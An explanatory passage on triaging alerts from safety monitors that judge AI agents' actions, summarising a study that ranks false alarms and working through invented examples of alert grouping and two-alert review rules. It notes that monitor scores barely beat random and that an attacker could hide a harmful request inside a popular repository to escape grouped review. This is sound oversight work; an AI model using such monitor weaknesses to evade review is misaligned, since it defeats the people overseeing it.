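Ranking alerts by score helps only if the scores still distinguish true alerts from false ones above the threshold, and they may not. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined 510 alarms from three monitors that judge the records of AI agents' actions. Across four combinations of monitor and dataset, between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were false. The benchmarks contained many unsafe examples, so the share of false alarms would probably be much higher in ordinary traffic, where harm is rare.

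Yan and colleagues tried to rank the false alarms first so that reviewers could clear them quickly. They had 40 examples of safe behaviour for each combination and no labels for the alarms. Ranking them is difficult because the monitor accepted the known safe examples but flagged the false alarms, so a ranker trained to tell the two groups apart could learn to repeat the monitor's mistakes.

To avoid this, the researchers shift the internal representations of the safe examples towards the point where the monitor would raise an alarm. During training, they also reduce the penalty for ranking a plausible false alarm as safe. Rankers trained this way often disagree, so the researchers train a final ranker on each alarm's median position across several of them. Finally, they adjust the order using similarities between alarms and the safe examples.

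| Order of the queue | False alarms among the first 27 | Among the first 52 | Among the first 104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (expected) | 12.7 | 24.4 | 48.7 |
| Monitor's own score, least risky first | 12 | 24 | 50 |
| A small language model that judges each alarm again | 18 | 28 | 50 |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 22.7 | 37 | 65 |

(The first row is a calculation from the 239 false alarms among the 510, and the last is an average over three training runs.)

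The monitors' own scores ranked the alarms no better than a random order. The new method did much better near the top of the list, but its average AUROC over all the alarms was only 0.62, compared with 0.55 for the monitors' scores. An operator who wants to find harm first would start from the bottom of the list, where the new method's advantage may be smaller.

Closing the top-ranked alarms unread would also be a mistake. In a larger set of 4,054 alarms, the first 5% of the list (about 200 alarms) contained 94 false alarms, compared with 66 for the best single earlier method. That is a clear improvement, but more than half of the alarms at the top were real. Yan and colleagues intend the ranking as a guide for reviewers and keep every alarm active.

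#### Grouping similar alerts

Benign shift often produces many alerts with the same cause, such as a popular code repository or a form that thousands of employees paste in. Deduplication groups these alerts so that a reviewer reads one from each group. Suppose 12,000 false alerts on long prompts come from 300 repositories, and the team can read 1,000 alerts a day. Reading every alert would take 12 days, while reading one per repository would take less than a day.

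| How the team chooses | Harmful conversations found |
|---|---|
| At random | 4 |
| Highest scores first | 46 |
| One alert per repository, then at random | 9 |
| One alert per repository, then highest scores first | 55 |

The numbers are invented and use the same normal model as before. Grouping recovers most of the detections lost to the shift, because the 300 repositories now take up at most 300 places in the queue. If the scores were as uninformative as those from Yan and colleagues' monitors, reviewing the highest scores first would work no better than reviewing at random, but grouping would still roughly double what the team finds.

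The table assumes that none of the 80 detected conversations belongs to one of the groups. An attacker could break that assumption by adding a harmful request to a well-known repository, and a reviewer who has dismissed one alert from the group may never see the others. Grouping alerts by the passage that triggered them, instead of by the whole prompt, would reduce this risk. The team could also keep reading a few random alerts from each group.

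#### Waiting for a second alert

Waiting before acting on an alert can also shorten the queue. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for deciding how to respond, because acting on every signal is expensive when intruders are rare, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. A simple rule based on this idea is to review a user only after two alerts in the same week.

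For a harmless user with ten conversations a week and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one false alert is 1%. The chance of two or more is 0.0045%, if the alerts are independent. But benign shift affects some users far more than others. A user whose long prompts have a false-positive rate of 1.2% has an 11% chance of at least one alert and a 0.6% chance of two or more. If one alert triggers a review, this user is about 11 times as likely as the first to face one. If a review requires two alerts, the ratio is over 130.

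The rule would therefore greatly reduce the number of harmless users under review, but it would concentrate the remaining reviews on people whose ordinary work the monitor scores as unusual. It would also miss anyone who makes a single harmful request and leaves.
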